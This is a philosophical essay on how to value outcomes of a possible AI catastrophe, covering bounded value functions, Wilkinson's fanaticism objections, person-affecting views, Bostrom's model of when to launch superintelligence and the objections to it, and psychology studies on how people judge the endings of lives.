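The past can matter even on the total view if the estimator doesn't maximise expected total value. Many people are unwilling to maximise it because doing so commits them to giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Wilkinson, who thinks we should accept this commitment, calls it fanaticism. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 to save someone from malaria with certainty, or can pay for research that will almost certainly achieve nothing but has a minuscule chance of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives.

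Some economists avoid fanaticism with a bounded value function. Let X be the total value of history, including the past, and suppose that it is never negative. Then let

U = X/(X + 1,000)

U is 0.5 when X is 1,000 and 0.9 when X is 9,000, and it never reaches 1. Since U always rises with X, it ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as the total view does, so the past makes a difference only when there is risk.

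Suppose humanity can choose between a sure gain of 20 units and a 1% chance of gaining 10,000. The table gives the expected increase in U.

| Value already realised | Sure gain of 20 | 1% chance of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0091 |
| 9,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

The sure gain is more than twice as good as the gamble when nothing has been realised so far, but the gamble is about two and a half times as good when 9,000 units have been realised, even though the probability and the sizes of the gains are the same. The ranking changes when the past is worth 1,475 units. Starting from zero, gaining 10,000 units takes U most of the way to its upper bound, so it raises U only 46 times as much as gaining 20 does, and a 1% chance of 10,000 is worth less than a sure 20. Starting from 9,000, the curve is much straighter over the same range, and 10,000 units are worth about 250 times as much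 as 20. This ratio approaches 500, which is 10,000 divided by 20, as the past grows. A large past therefore makes the bounded function behave like simple addition for gains of a given size, much as a large background population does with the average view.

Delaying catastrophe here means moving a percentage point of probability from early loss to late loss, and preventing it means moving one from late loss to survival. In the original version of the three histories, delay was worth 1/199 as much as prevention on the cumulative count. With the bounded function and no past value, delay is worth about half as much as prevention, because the 500 units in the late-loss history take U a third of the way to its ceiling. With 9,000 units already realised, delay is worth about 1/18 as much. Two estimators who agree on every probability and every future benefit could therefore spend a safety budget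 quite differently because they disagree about past value.

Estimators could also disagree because they start counting at different dates. An estimator who counts from today would plan to take the gamble in some later year if humanity had realised 9,000 units of value by then. If she restarted the count in that year, she would take the sure gain instead.

The exponential form U = 1 − exp(−X/K) never produces such reversals. If the past is worth P and an option adds R, U rises by

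exp(−P/K) × [1 − exp(−R/K)]

The past appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every option. With K at 1,000 and no past value, the sure gain is worth 0.0198 and the gamble 0.0100. With 9,000 units already realised, both figures shrink by a factor of about 8,100, and the sure gain is still worth more. This form suits an estimator who wants a ceiling on value but doesn't want to estimate past value.

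### The Indology objection

Wilkinson objects to both kinds of bounded function. Under his principle of Background Independence, if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same fixed amount to every outcome of both. The function X/(X + 1,000) violates this principle, since adding 9,000 reversed the ranking. He regards this violation as a severe version of the Egyptology objection, because which gamble humanity should take could depend on how good life was in ancient Egypt.

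The exponential form satisfies the principle and avoids fanaticism. With K at 1,000, a 1% chance of any prize, however large, is worth less than 0.01, so it never beats a sure 20 units. Wilkinson's Indology objection, which concerns uncertainty about the past, targets views like this one. It is named after the study of India, including the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley.

Suppose the estimator doesn't know what those centuries in the Indus Valley were worth, and her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose very thick tails make very good and very bad values fairly likely. The curve is centred on zero, with half of its probability between −2,000 and 2,000 units. She adds this uncertain amount to both of her options. The chance that history's total value is at least zero is 50.3% with the sure gain and 50.4% with the gamble. The chance that it is at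 least 10,000 is 6.3% with the sure gain and 6.7% with the gamble.

The gamble also gives the better chance of reaching every other total. It therefore stochastically dominates the sure gain, so she should take it. Wilkinson regards preferring a dominant option as an extremely weak requirement.

However, she could first spend years on research and find out exactly what the Indus Valley civilisation was worth. Whatever figure she found, Background Independence would require her to take the sure gain. She therefore knows that the research would change her mind, yet for now she must reject the sure gain. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational and worse than fanaticism.

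The exponential form gives no ranking in this case, because the very bad possibilities make the expected value of U infinitely negative for both options. The contradiction appears when we use dominance to rank them instead. If the tails were thinner and both expected values finite, the exponential form would prefer the sure gain both before and after the research. A defender can therefore deny that anyone should be so uncertain about the past, and Wilkinson allows that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out the distributions that cause the problem. He also cites Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has roughly the required shape. It would be harder to deny that we are that uncertain about the whole universe.

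Someone who uses X/(X + 1,000) can accept that what further value is worth depends on the past and still avoid the Indology objection, at least while totals can't be negative. Her expected U before the research is the average of what it would be after each possible finding, so if she would prefer the sure gain whatever she found, she prefers it now. If different findings would lead her to different choices, the research is useful to her, and wanting to do it isn't irrational.

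Wilkinson would still ask why the past should affect what a further unit is worth. It makes sense for the hundredth apple to matter less than the first, he says, but a unit of moral value is by definition always worth one unit. A defender can agree and say that U measures how she weighs chances, not how good outcomes are. Her main aim might be for history as a whole not to be a failure. If 9,000 good units have already occurred, that aim is mostly secure, and she can take a long shot with little risk to it. If nothing good has happened yet, she has reason to take the sure 20 units. The past matters to her choice because it is part of the history she cares about. But this reply does not explain why U should level off around 1,000 units rather than a million, and the choice between the sure gain and the gamble can depend on that number.

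Philosophers still disagree about these arguments. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines the Indology objection and a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of the Egyptology argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

Defenders of bounded value also have a counterexample. Suppose a game pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so that its expected value is infinite. Two separate plays are equally good. But any actual payout is finite, so someone who maximises expected total value and sees the result of the first play will always wish she had the second instead. She knows this before she looks, just as the estimator knows what her research on the Indus Valley would lead her to choose.

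## Views that give special weight to people and things that already exist

Most of the theories discussed so far value a happy year equally whether it belongs to someone alive today or to someone who may never be born. Many people disagree, because they think a catastrophe in year 50 would be terrible for the people it killed, but that people who would have been born in year 5,000 lose nothing, since they never exist. Person-affecting views develop this thought. The strictest version counts only what happens to people alive at the time of the decision.

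### The three histories for people alive today

Suppose everyone lives to exactly 80 unless a catastrophe comes first, and there are as many people of each age as of any other. People alive today then have 40 more years on average. If AI gives them a total of 10 units a year at first, and each person receives the same share every year until they die, survival is worth 400 units to them. The late-loss catastrophe makes no difference to anyone who is now over 30, but it takes 30 years from a newborn. On average it leaves people with 34.4 of their 40 years, worth about 344 units.

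| History | Probability | Value for people alive today | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Late loss | 30% | 344 | 103 |
| Survival | 60% | 400 | 240 |
| Total | | | 343 |

Late loss supplies 30% of the expected value here, compared with 0.25% on the total view. An estimator who scored it at zero would get 240 instead of 343 and would also choose the wrong safety measures. For people alive today, moving one percentage point of probability from early loss to late loss is worth 3.4 units, while moving one from late loss to survival is worth only 0.6. Delaying the catastrophe is therefore worth about six times as much as preventing it, whereas on the total view prevention was worth 199 times as much as delay. The survival-only count is badly wrong for people who don't care about the very distant future, although it works best for those who do.

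Another version counts everyone who will exist whichever option we choose. If the catastrophe comes as a surprise, the same children are born during the boom in both late loss and survival, so this version also counts them when comparing those two histories. People alive in year 50 would lose 400 units, so moving a percentage point of probability from late loss to survival is worth 4 units, slightly more than delay. Under the strict version, the same loss counts as 56 units today, because most of the victims have not been born, and as 400 only when year 50 arrives.

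### When the victims have already had good lives

A person-affecting view needs an account of why death is bad for the person who dies. Epicurus argued that it isn't, because she no longer exists once it has happened. The usual reply is that death deprives her of the life she would have had. McMahan calls the simplest version the Life Comparative Account. On this account, the badness of a death is the difference in value between the longer life she would have had and the shorter one she had. The years before death are part of both lives, so they cancel out, just as humanity's past does when we compare options.

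Suppose a woman of 20 and a woman of 80 both die, and each would otherwise have had ten more good years. Their losses are equal, yet the younger woman's death seems the greater misfortune. McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, proposes discounting misfortunes for previous gains, so that a loss is less of a misfortune for someone who has already had a great deal from life. As an illustration, if we multiply each loss by 80/(80 + age), the younger woman's ten years count as eight and the older woman's as five. The discount changes only how bad we judge each death to be, and leaves the value of each life the same.

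Past good can also make death worse. In *Death and Decline*, Thieme defends a backward-looking account on which death is bad in one respect because it is a decline from a good life.

A related idea in health ethics is the "fair innings" argument, which John Harris discussed in *The Value of Life* (1985) and the economist Alan Williams developed in 1997. On this view, if only one of two people can be treated, fairness favours a 30-year-old over an 85-year-old, because the 85-year-old has already had her share of life and the 30-year-old would miss years that most people get. Bostrom distinguishes this from what he calls the "full cup" view, that life beyond about seventy adds little value for the person living it. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would lengthen to match, but on the full cup view the years after about seventy would still add little.

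Bostrom rejects the "full cup" idea, which he thinks seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain that advanced medicine might remove. Even without such medicine, when researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health, more than two thirds said they would give up at most a month.

He also doubts that having lived fewer years so far gives anyone a stronger claim. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to favour the 10-year-old merely because he has lived fewer years so far, since each would live 30 years without the drug and 50 with it. A fair innings argument based on complete lifespans is compatible with this judgement.

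### Why a species has no innings

If either idea carried over to humanity, the fifty good years in late loss would make the extinction in year 50 less bad. But the people who gained from those years only partly overlap with the people who lose from the extinction. A woman who died in year 45 after a long and happy life gained a lot and loses nothing from the extinction, while a child born in year 48 has gained two years and loses 78. We can discount each victim's loss for that person's previous gains, which reduces the misfortune of the older victims, but it would be a mistake to add up everyone's gains and set them against the child's loss.

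A discount for humanity as a whole would also give bad advice. Suppose that in the golden age that yields 200,000 units, somebody finds a way in year 49 to prevent the extinction. If we multiplied humanity's loss by 100,000/(100,000 + past gains), the 99,500 units at stake would count as about 33,000, although the same people would die and the same future would disappear. One could say that the discount should guide how sorry we feel about the loss, not how hard we try to prevent it, but then it doesn't belong in the estimate.

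Fairness is even harder to transfer from individuals to humanity. The fair innings argument is about who should get something scarce, and it depends on comparing one person's lifespan with other people's. No second humanity is competing with ours, and there is no obvious normal span for humanity. Handfield, in *A good exit*, quotes Lenman's remark that if humans go on for countless millennia, today will seem to have been the childhood of the species, and if we disappear tomorrow it will seem to have been our old age. On this view, humanity can't die young in the way that a person can.

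The fair innings argument applies to different generations within the same catastrophe. An early and risky launch of superintelligence could deprive young people of a normal lifespan, which people of 85 have already had. Bostrom thinks that prioritising the worse off would on balance favour launching sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But he accepts that the full cup view would favour a considerably later launch.

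### Bostrom's case for launching

Bostrom's paper applies a person-affecting view to the decision of whether and when to launch superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and launching superintelligence to an operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually kill the patient anyway. About 170,000 people already die every day.

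His simplest model, a go/no-go choice, compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

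(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The general formula adds the quality of life before and after the launch, q₀ and q₁, and the corresponding annual death rates, m₀ and m₁:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

If life expectancy after the launch were only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The figure of 97% depends heavily on years that are centuries away. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, Bostrom's medium rate, and no change in the quality of life, the limit falls to about 44%. Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. With his medium setting for this and no time preference, the limit is about 93%, treating 40 and 1,400 years as certain lengths.

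His other models let people wait while the system becomes safer. In the basic one, p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and that chance falls continuously at rate r. The expected number of years that a person has left, if the launch happens at time t, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch, allowing for the chance that they die of something else first. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by life expectancy afterwards. A failed launch removes the second term but does not change the first. The formula is therefore a cumulative count that covers only people alive today.

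How much this matters depends on how large the potential gain is. Suppose the risk would be 50% today and would fall by 5% of its current level each year.

| | 1,400 years after success | 60 years after success |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to wait | 8.8 years | 29.7 years |
| Risk at launch | 32% | 11% |
| Expected years before launch | 7.9 | 20.9 |
| Expected years after launch | 766 | 25.5 |
| Total | 774 | 46.4 |

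When success brings 1,400 years, the years before the launch are about 1% of the total, and an estimator could ignore them. When success brings 60 years, they are 45% of the total. An estimator who ignored them would then prefer an immediate launch, with its 30 expected years, to waiting three decades for an expected 25.5 years after the launch, even though waiting gives people 46.4 years in all.

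In the models with diminishing returns, a person's total is the years she has between today and the launch if the launch fails, and those years plus all later ones if it succeeds. The more years she has before the launch, the less the later years add. The models don't count years lived before today, so a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same prospects get the same result. If Bostrom counted from birth instead, an extra year would add less for the older person, and the model would include something close to McMahan's discount for previous gains.

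In a more detailed version, safety improves fastest just after the system is ready, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a badly organised pause could backfire, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

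### Objections to the bargain

The mathematician Olle Häggström is not persuaded by that disclaimer. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the approach a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticised. The bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a person-affecting assumption. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations until later, when it may be too late.

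Häggström also points out that existing people, himself included, care about more than their own wellbeing, such as the fate of future generations. He expects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% risk of everyone being killed in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. So a view that takes existing people seriously need not be indifferent to what happens after them. Bostrom discusses concern for children and grandchildren, but he suggests that concern for parents and grandparents roughly balances it, and he considers only people alive today.

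Häggström also objects that the people affected haven't consented. He would not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. This objection would hold even if every number in the model were right, just as a surgeon who correctly predicts that an operation will help still has to ask the patient.

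In an online discussion of the paper, one reader raised a further objection based on a footnote, where Bostrom says the probability of doom can also be understood as the expected fraction of the population that dies. In the go/no-go model, a 97% chance that everybody dies is then as good as the certain death of 97% of people in exchange for 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about leaving survivors who could have children and carry on what we value should think the first is worse.

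Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that the second bargain produces extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. Both differences are real, but the model includes neither. Adding diminishing returns to each person's years wouldn't distinguish the bargains either, because each person faces the same chances in both.

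Bostrom also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more plausible view, worth examining separately. That is a reasonable approach, but it means that nobody can adopt the 97% figure without first deciding how much weight the other components should get.

The reader who raised the footnote also suspected that the launch would never come, because in every year the people then alive would have the same reason to wait. The basic model avoids this problem because the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), about 32% in the example, and that threshold doesn't change over time. But Bostrom sees a danger outside the model. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, a new group with the same preference may have replaced them by the launch date.

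### Dying out and no longer existing

The difference between the two bargains is whether extinction is worse than the deaths that bring it about. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, organises the whole debate around this question by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or premature death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction could be bad, while on further-loss views there is also something else bad about it, such as the absence of future happiness or the end of science and art.

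*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) explains the difference between equivalence views and Derek Parfit's view using three of Parfit's cases: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. On both kinds of view, things get steadily worse as deaths rise from zero to 99%. An equivalence theorist counts the last survivor's death as one more death, while Parfit also counts the loss of the entire future, which he thinks far outweighs all the earlier deaths.

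In the running example, people killed in year 50 lose 400 units they would have enjoyed, and the suffering involved makes things worse. For an equivalence theorist, this is the whole loss. On the total view, one kind of further-loss view, the loss of future wellbeing is 99,500 units, including these 400.

Superintelligence could also end humanity without killing anyone. Torres imagines a system that convinces everyone, through good arguments and without coercion, that having children is wrong, so humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection, but on a further-loss view this could still be a colossal tragedy. If the system instead killed everyone instantly and painlessly, equivalence theorists would disagree among themselves, because followers of Epicurus, unlike most people, see no harm in such a death.

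Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but still wants strong measures against extinction. The deaths of more than 8 billion people would be horrific, and if people knew the end was coming, they could not take comfort, as they can in every other disaster, in knowing that it is not the end of the world. Most pro-extinctionists also condemn mass killing, but they think the state of the world after extinction would be better than our continued existence.

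People who agree that extinction is bad may mean different things by "extinction". Torres points out that under Bostrom's definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, a superintelligence that killed us all might itself count as humanity, in which case humanity would not be extinct. An estimator has to decide whether the flow of value after year 50 is zero in such a case.

Handfield places the most important reasons to avoid extinction with the people who would be last. They have begun projects that need successors, and they lose something when nobody carries these on. To describe this, he divides a generation's wellbeing into private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which depend on what later generations do:

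wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here i is the generation and n is the number of generations there will ever be.

Suppose that 1 of the 10 units in each good year is a shared good that people get only if humanity lasts another twenty years. A catastrophe in year 50 then removes one unit from each of the twenty years before it, so late loss is worth 480 instead of 500. Even a view concerned only with how lives go for the people who live them may therefore have to give up time-separability. But survival also loses 20 units when humanity ends in year 10,000, so postponing extinction moves this loss to other people.

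Handfield points out that deferring extinction benefits the generation that would otherwise have been last, while the new last generation can't complain that the deferral made it worse off, because those people would never have existed without it. Person-affecting reasons therefore always favour one more generation, even if its lives would be wretched. Handfield thinks lives will become wretched if humanity lasts long enough, as the sun expands and usable energy runs out. People would then have strong reasons of their own to continue and an impartial reason to stop, which he regards as a possible tragedy. Late loss is far from that point, because it cuts off 9,950 good years.

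### Keeping what already exists

In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), which Torres cites, the sole survivor of a plague mourns the poetry, music, science and laughter that have vanished with the people. Part of this loss is the loss of future enjoyment. But one might also think that existing things have a claim on us because they exist, as existing people do on a person-affecting view.

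The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this idea in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that if something is valuable, we have a reason to keep it even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who would always make the exchange, he argued, cares about the amount of value and treats valuable things only as containers for it. Cohen also thought it reasonable to be attached to a thing because of one's history with it, and gave the example of a worn pencil eraser he had kept since he started teaching. In his view, a large enough improvement can still outweigh the bias towards existing value and justify a replacement.

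We can express the bias as a premium. Suppose an old library is worth 100 units and its loss counts for 20% more. Burning it down then counts as a loss of 120, which is worse than the loss of 100 from deciding not to build an equally good library, even though the world ends up with one library fewer in both cases. An estimator would accept replacing the old library with one worth 130, but not with one worth 110.

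In "Conservatisms about the Valuable" (2022), Jacob Nebel distinguishes three explanations for the intuition that valuable things that already exist deserve special weight. Existential conservatism appeals to the existence of valuable things, and attitudinal conservatism to the attitudes we should have towards them. Nebel finds problems in both and suggests that a third explanation, object-affecting conservatism, can solve them. It treats objects similarly to how person-affecting views treat people. On this view, destroying a painting is bad for that painting, but failing to create one isn't bad for any painting, because the painting never exists.

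Whether anything can be bad for a painting is open to dispute. We say that damp is bad for a painting, but a sceptic will reply that we only mean it is bad for the people who want to look at the painting. The object-affecting explanation works only if the painting has a good of its own, and it is easier to believe that a forest or a species has one than that an eraser does.

A premium on existing things makes late loss worse, but still leaves it better than early loss. Extinction today would also destroy the libraries and paintings we have now. Late loss would be worse than early loss only if the premium on things created during the boom exceeded the 500 units people enjoyed in those fifty years.

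Which things receive the premium also depends on the date. Today a planner might intend to build one library in year 10 and replace it in year 30 with another worth 10% more. By year 30 the first library exists, so the premium gives her a reason to keep it. She can avoid this inconsistency by giving the premium to everything that will exist by the time of each replacement, but then she no longer gives special weight only to what exists now.

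Humanity itself may be one of the things worth keeping. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two reasons for wanting it to last. One is that more happy lives are better, and the other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and the right response is to sustain it. Someone who accepts only the second reason can hold that creating an extra happy person is neutral and still think extinction would be a great loss. She needn't want a larger population, just as someone who values tigers wants them to survive without wanting as many as possible.

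On Frick's view, something of value would be lost in year 50 even if everyone then alive had already had a full life. But the view doesn't settle how to put that loss into an estimate. If humanity's existence is worth 1 unit a year in addition to people's wellbeing, late loss rises to 550 units and survival to 110,000, and their ratio doesn't change. If it matters only that humanity lasts for some reasonable time, the difference between late loss and survival could be much smaller. A reason to sustain humanity can also conflict with the interests of those who would live in it, most obviously in the bleak final era that Handfield describes.

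### Counting a thing and its benefits

An estimate that assigns value to existing things can easily count that value twice, once for the things themselves and again for their future benefits. If a library is worth 100 units only because it would give readers 2 units a year for another fifty years, those 100 units are already included in the total for future benefits.

An estimator can check whether the building needs its own entry by imagining that an identical library replaces it overnight, so that the readers lose nothing. If she still thinks something has been lost, she can add its value. For example, adding 10 units for the original manuscripts raises the total loss from 100 to 110. She should apply the same test to Cohen's premium. If she values old buildings more because people enjoy their age, the flow already counts that enjoyment.

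Saving creates a similar problem. Suppose the 10 units a year during the boom measured what people produced, and that they enjoyed 8 and invested 2 in projects that would pay off only after year 50. In survival, the benefits of those projects are counted when people enjoy them, so counting the 2 units as well would count them twice. In late loss, the catastrophe destroys the projects before they pay off, so people have enjoyed only 400 of the 500 units they produced. An estimate based on output, such as GDP, would therefore overstate the value realised in late loss.

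The 99,500 units lost on the total view already include the years that the people killed in year 50 would otherwise have lived. Beyond that, the estimate might need to add only pain, terror or the wrong of killing, if it has left these out.

Someone who gives existing people extra weight can deliberately count their loss more than once, as long as she says so. If she weights it ten times as heavily as the loss of people who don't yet exist, the total loss from the extinction in year 50 is 103,100 units, and the victims' share is about 4%. In the version where survival lasts only 200 years, the total is 5,100 units and their share is 78%.

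## Whether judgements about endings are evidence about value

Velleman and Dorsey appeal to what people would think of lives that go uphill or downhill. Psychologists have put similar questions to thousands of people. Their surveys measure what people believe about value, which doesn't by itself establish what is valuable. The results still matter, because the case for marking down late loss rests largely on intuition, and an intuition is weaker evidence if it comes from a way of judging that leads to mistakes elsewhere.

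### The James Dean effect

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi's *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001) reports three studies in which people rated how desirable various lives were. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that continued for some mildly pleasant years. The psychologists called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. People also rated a terrible life as better with some moderately bad years added at the end than without them. The psychologists named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who survived the Soviet labour camps. Adding the moderate years in the middle of a life had a weaker effect.

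According to Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, a summary of a chapter in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, doubling the happy life of Jen, one of the invented characters, from 30 years to 60 did not change how desirable people thought it was. Adding five "slightly happy" years lowered their ratings of its total happiness. We would expect both results if people were averaging. If a happy year counts as 10 and a slightly happy year as 4, adding five slightly happy years to thirty happy ones raises the sum from 300 to 320 but lowers the average from 10 to about 9.1. Adding thirty more happy years instead doubles the sum and leaves the average at 10.

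The James Dean effect is awkward evidence for the view that late loss is bad because of how it ends, since in late loss humanity stops at its highest level. Suppose that it instead went on for another hundred years at 4 units a year. The total would rise from 500 to 900 units and the average would fall from 10 to 6, so people who judged humanity as they judged Jen would prefer extinction in year 50. Under the penalty for falling, by contrast, the longer history is better by 400 units, because humanity drops from 10 units to zero in both histories, in one step or in two, and the penalties are equal. The effect fits better with ranking histories by their average level, and the follower of Lenman who thought late loss and survival equally good ranked them this way.

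### Cold water and film clips

Kahneman and three colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in "When More Pain Is Preferred to Less" (1993). In one trial, each of 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which still hurt but not as much. Of the 32 volunteers, 22 said they would rather repeat the longer trial.

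The peak-end rule, that people judge a past experience roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its last one, explains this choice. If the pain stays at level 8 throughout the short trial, that trial scores 8. If the pain in the long trial falls steadily from 8 to 6 during the extra half-minute, that trial scores 7, although it contains 690 units of pain (level multiplied by seconds) and the short one contains 480.

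*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) reports that people also neglect duration when they judge films. In one study, 32 people watched pleasant and unpleasant clips of different lengths. They rated their feelings as they watched and rated each clip as a whole afterwards. In another, 96 people ranked the same clips by how much each had contributed to an overall experience of pleasantness or unpleasantness.

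Kahneman and Riis (2005), in *Living, and Thinking About It*, distinguish the "experiencing self", who lives through each moment, from the "remembering self", who looks back and makes the choices. They call the preference for the longer trial misguided because anyone who repeats that trial will suffer more. A critic of shape views can make the same objection to people's judgements about Jen. People who overlook duration when they judge a minute of pain probably also overlook it when they judge a life or a history, so their judgements don't show that value isn't additive over time.

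The defender can fairly reply that we can tell the volunteers chose badly because the long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more. We have no comparable reason to think people are wrong about Jen, since the dispute is about whether five slightly happy years improve a very happy life. To call the neglect of duration an error in her case, the critic has to assume that duration matters in the way it does on the total view.

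But defenders can't accept all of these responses either. Few of them believe that a very happy life of 60 years is no better than one of 30. The peak-end rule would also give late loss and survival the same score, because both peak and end at 10 units a year, although survival lasts 200 times as long. A defender who relies on people's dislike of bad endings but dismisses their neglect of duration needs a reason to trust one and not the other.

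Kahneman's chapter also describes a thought experiment that is closer to late loss. At the end of a holiday, somebody will destroy all your pictures and give you a potion that wipes out your memories of it. Margin Notes reports that most people think the holiday would then lose most of its value, and that some wouldn't bother to go. Nobody remembers the boom after the catastrophe in year 50, so these people may well feel that it was worth little too. But by the same reasoning, agony would be nearly harmless if it were forgotten. Parfit's patient knows that a drug will make him forget his painful operation, and he still hopes that it isn't ahead of him.

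### How much happiness was in the life

Adding five slightly happy years to Jen's life cannot reduce its total happiness, whatever it does to the life's value. If people rate her total happiness lower anyway, they have either made a mistake or answered a different question. Defenders of shape views should find this more worrying than the fall in how desirable people rate her life.

Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, found a similar problem with endings that come after the person's death. Sixty-eight students at the University of Pennsylvania read 18 short life stories and rated each from 0 to 100. In one story, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. In another version, people find out after his death that the drug causes birth defects and has done more harm than good. In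 another story, José, a political activist, spends forty years in a terrible prison and dies there. In the other version of his story, his country later honours him as a hero and martyr.

| Life | Rating | Story ends at death | With later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | Goodness | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Alex | Total happiness | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| José | Goodness | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| José | Total happiness | 30.0 | 38.8 |

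The students could not look back at their earlier ratings. When they rated a story about an ordinary man called Jerry a second time, its average goodness rating changed by only 2.9 points, so inconsistency is unlikely to explain the large shifts for Alex and José. Even with José's posthumous fame, the students rated his life well below Jerry's, which they rated at 68.1.

A defender can cite the goodness ratings as evidence that later events change what a life is worth. But the ratings of total happiness moved too, even though neither man learned what happened after he died, so the happiness in his life can't have changed. Rozin and Stellar consider several explanations. The new ending may have coloured everything about the life, the students may have struggled to set aside something they knew and Alex didn't, or some of them may not have taken "total happiness" to mean the sum of what he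 felt.

The happiness ratings moved about half as far as the goodness ratings. If the same colouring affected both equally, it would account for 13 of the 28 points that Alex lost on goodness, and the shape theorist could still explain the other 15. The equal effect is a guess, but it suggests that the critic can explain only part of the drop.

Alex's story also differs from late loss because his drug was harmful from the start, so readers learn from the later discovery that he never achieved what he seemed to have achieved. In late loss, the cures of year 20 really did work until the catastrophe in year 50. José's story is a cleaner test because his country's recognition really does come later. But it shows people raising their estimate of a bad life, whereas late loss would require them to lower their estimate of a good one.

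Rozin and Stellar also asked 38 other students how interesting a book or film each life would make. Across 17 stories, these ratings had almost no relation to ratings of how good the lives were (a correlation of 0.06). José's life, with its posthumous fame, was rated the best story but the second-worst life. So people weren't simply confusing a good life with a gripping plot. This doesn't count against Velleman's view that events in a life can give one another meaning, since they could do so in a dull story too.

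### Showing people both options

Some biases disappear when people see the options together. In "A Wrinkle in Time" (2008), the psychologists Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked people to imagine five hours of tedious data entry and say how much they should be paid. People who imagined doing the work a month from now asked for about $125, while those who imagined having done it a month ago asked for about $62. When the same people considered both past and future events, the difference disappeared. The psychologists inferred that people regarded the difference as irrational. They also found that thinking about future events aroused stronger feelings, which explained the higher valuations.

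An evaluator in year 50 might feel that humanity's past fifty good years matter less than fifty equally good years ahead. She could be making the same mistake. She would be right to leave the past out when comparing her options, because it is the same under all of them, but her feeling would be poor evidence that the past is worth less.

The preference for Jen's shorter life held up in a similar test. Kahneman recalls in his book that he urged Diener's group to ask the same people about both versions of her life, one straight after the other. He did not believe that reasonable people would say that five extra, slightly happy years made a life substantially worse, but they did, even after seeing both versions. This seems to favour the defender, because people who see both lives are less likely to overlook the difference in length than people who see only one.

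The test is imperfect in both directions. An illusion can survive a direct comparison, just as two lines of equal length can still look unequal after we have measured them. People who see both options may also drop a preference because they want to look consistent, without having changed their minds. A better test would be to explain the competing rules to people, point out that one life contains everything in the other plus five more good years, and see whether they changed their answers. A preference that survived this would be hard to blame on inattention, although a supporter of the total view could still think it was wrong.

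### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans about extinction on its own, and 78% called it bad. In later studies, they adapted Parfit's three cases and asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. People who pick the second difference regard extinction as uniquely bad.

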